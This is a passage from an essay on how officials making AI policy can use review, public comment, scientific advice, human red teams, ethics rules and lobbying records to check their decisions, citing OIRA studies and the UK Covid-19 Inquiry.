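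Review can change a rule without improving it. Simon Haeder and Susan Webb Yackee found that OIRA had significant influence under Presidents Bush and Obama and tended to make rules less strict, according to The Regulatory Review's *Does Presidential Ideology Influence OIRA Review?* (2019). People may disagree about whether that is an improvement, depending on whether they worry more about lost innovation or about catastrophe. Researchers often avoid this dispute by measuring something else. *Does OIRA Review Improve the Quality of Regulatory Impact Analysis?* (2011), for example, compares the quality and use of agencies' analysis with how long OIRA spent on the rules. Good analysis should help, but an agency can also commission analysis to justify a decision it has already made.

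Public comment lets an agency hear from people it didn't think to ask. A small AI company might point out that a reporting form requires data the company doesn't collect. However, writing a detailed comment takes time and money, and large companies have more of both than most people do.

Scientific advisers can tell a minister what the evidence supports, but they often present an agreed view that hides their disagreements. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer during the pandemic, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that ministers can't be expected to choose between rival scientific opinions in an emergency. The Inquiry accepted that this might be true during a crisis, but not beforehand, when there is time to argue. It wants ministers to say "tell me about the debate". A minister deciding how to test AI models could ask the same of CAISI's staff, and an adviser can help by reporting the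 best minority view unprompted.

A red team is a group that looks for flaws in a plan it did not write. The inquiry recommends recruiting red team members from outside the civil service, because they have less to fear from embarrassing a colleague. It also recommends including people who know little about the subject. As an example of what a non-expert can add, it describes a 2016 pandemic exercise in which officials asked the health secretary, Jeremy Hunt, to approve emptying every intensive care bed in the country. He refused, and officials then wrote new procedures for making such decisions.

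The evidence for organised disagreement comes mainly from laboratory experiments. Charles Schwenk's 1990 review of them found that groups made better decisions when someone argued against an expert's plan than when they relied on the expert alone. But Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (2001) that a person who really disagreed helped a group more than one playing devil's advocate. An official setting up a red team on an AI licensing bill should therefore recruit someone who opposes licensing. Civil Service World reported in *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report* that British ministers agree that red teams are effective but have not committed to bringing in outsiders.

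None of this proves that formal checks make AI policy better. It is much easier to measure whether a check changed a policy than whether it improved it, and nobody can see what an agency would have done without the check. Consulting is most clearly worthwhile when an official lacks a particular fact that someone else probably has.

### Secrecy, ethics rules and lobbying

Secrecy limits consultation where the unilateralist's curse is most dangerous. An evaluator with a classified finding can discuss it only with the few people authorised to see it, who have often read the same intelligence. The evaluator may be able to ask an outsider a general question, such as how long hospitals take to repair their software, but even that can reveal what the government has found.

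Officials also make many decisions without public comment. Executive orders don't require it, and export rules are largely exempt. The Commerce Department asked for comments on the AI Diffusion Rule only after publishing it. Officials also discuss disputes over export licences behind closed doors. A former chair of the committee that reviews these disputes admits in an article for the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims that this can frustrate companies. It also keeps outsiders from noticing and correcting errors.

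Ethics rules affect whom an official can ask and how. Officials can't give a company unpublished information to trade on, and may have to stay out of a matter that involves a recent employer. If an agency sets up a group of outsiders to give joint advice, the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 usually requires balanced membership and open meetings. The Act generally doesn't cover an official who asks people separately for their own views. Asking separately is also better for keeping one person's errors from influencing the others.

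Lobbyists use the same channels as everyone else. GAO found that outside parties had contacted OIRA about 11 of the 25 rules it significantly affected, and that in seven of those cases OIRA's recommendations resembled what the outsiders wanted. GAO could not tell whether the contacts had made a difference, since OIRA might have reached the same view anyway, and poor records made it harder to judge. An official who changes a draft after a call from Nvidia or Anthropic should write down who called, what they asked for and what evidence they gave, so that a colleague can check the decision later.

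Consultation can also take so long that the chance to act passes. The Entity List committee has to vote within 30 days of receiving a proposal unless every member agrees to wait, and OIRA generally has 90 days to review a rule. An official consulting informally can also set a deadline, and can send colleagues a draft with a specific question. "Tell me by Thursday what would make this backfire" is more likely to get a useful answer than a request for general comments.
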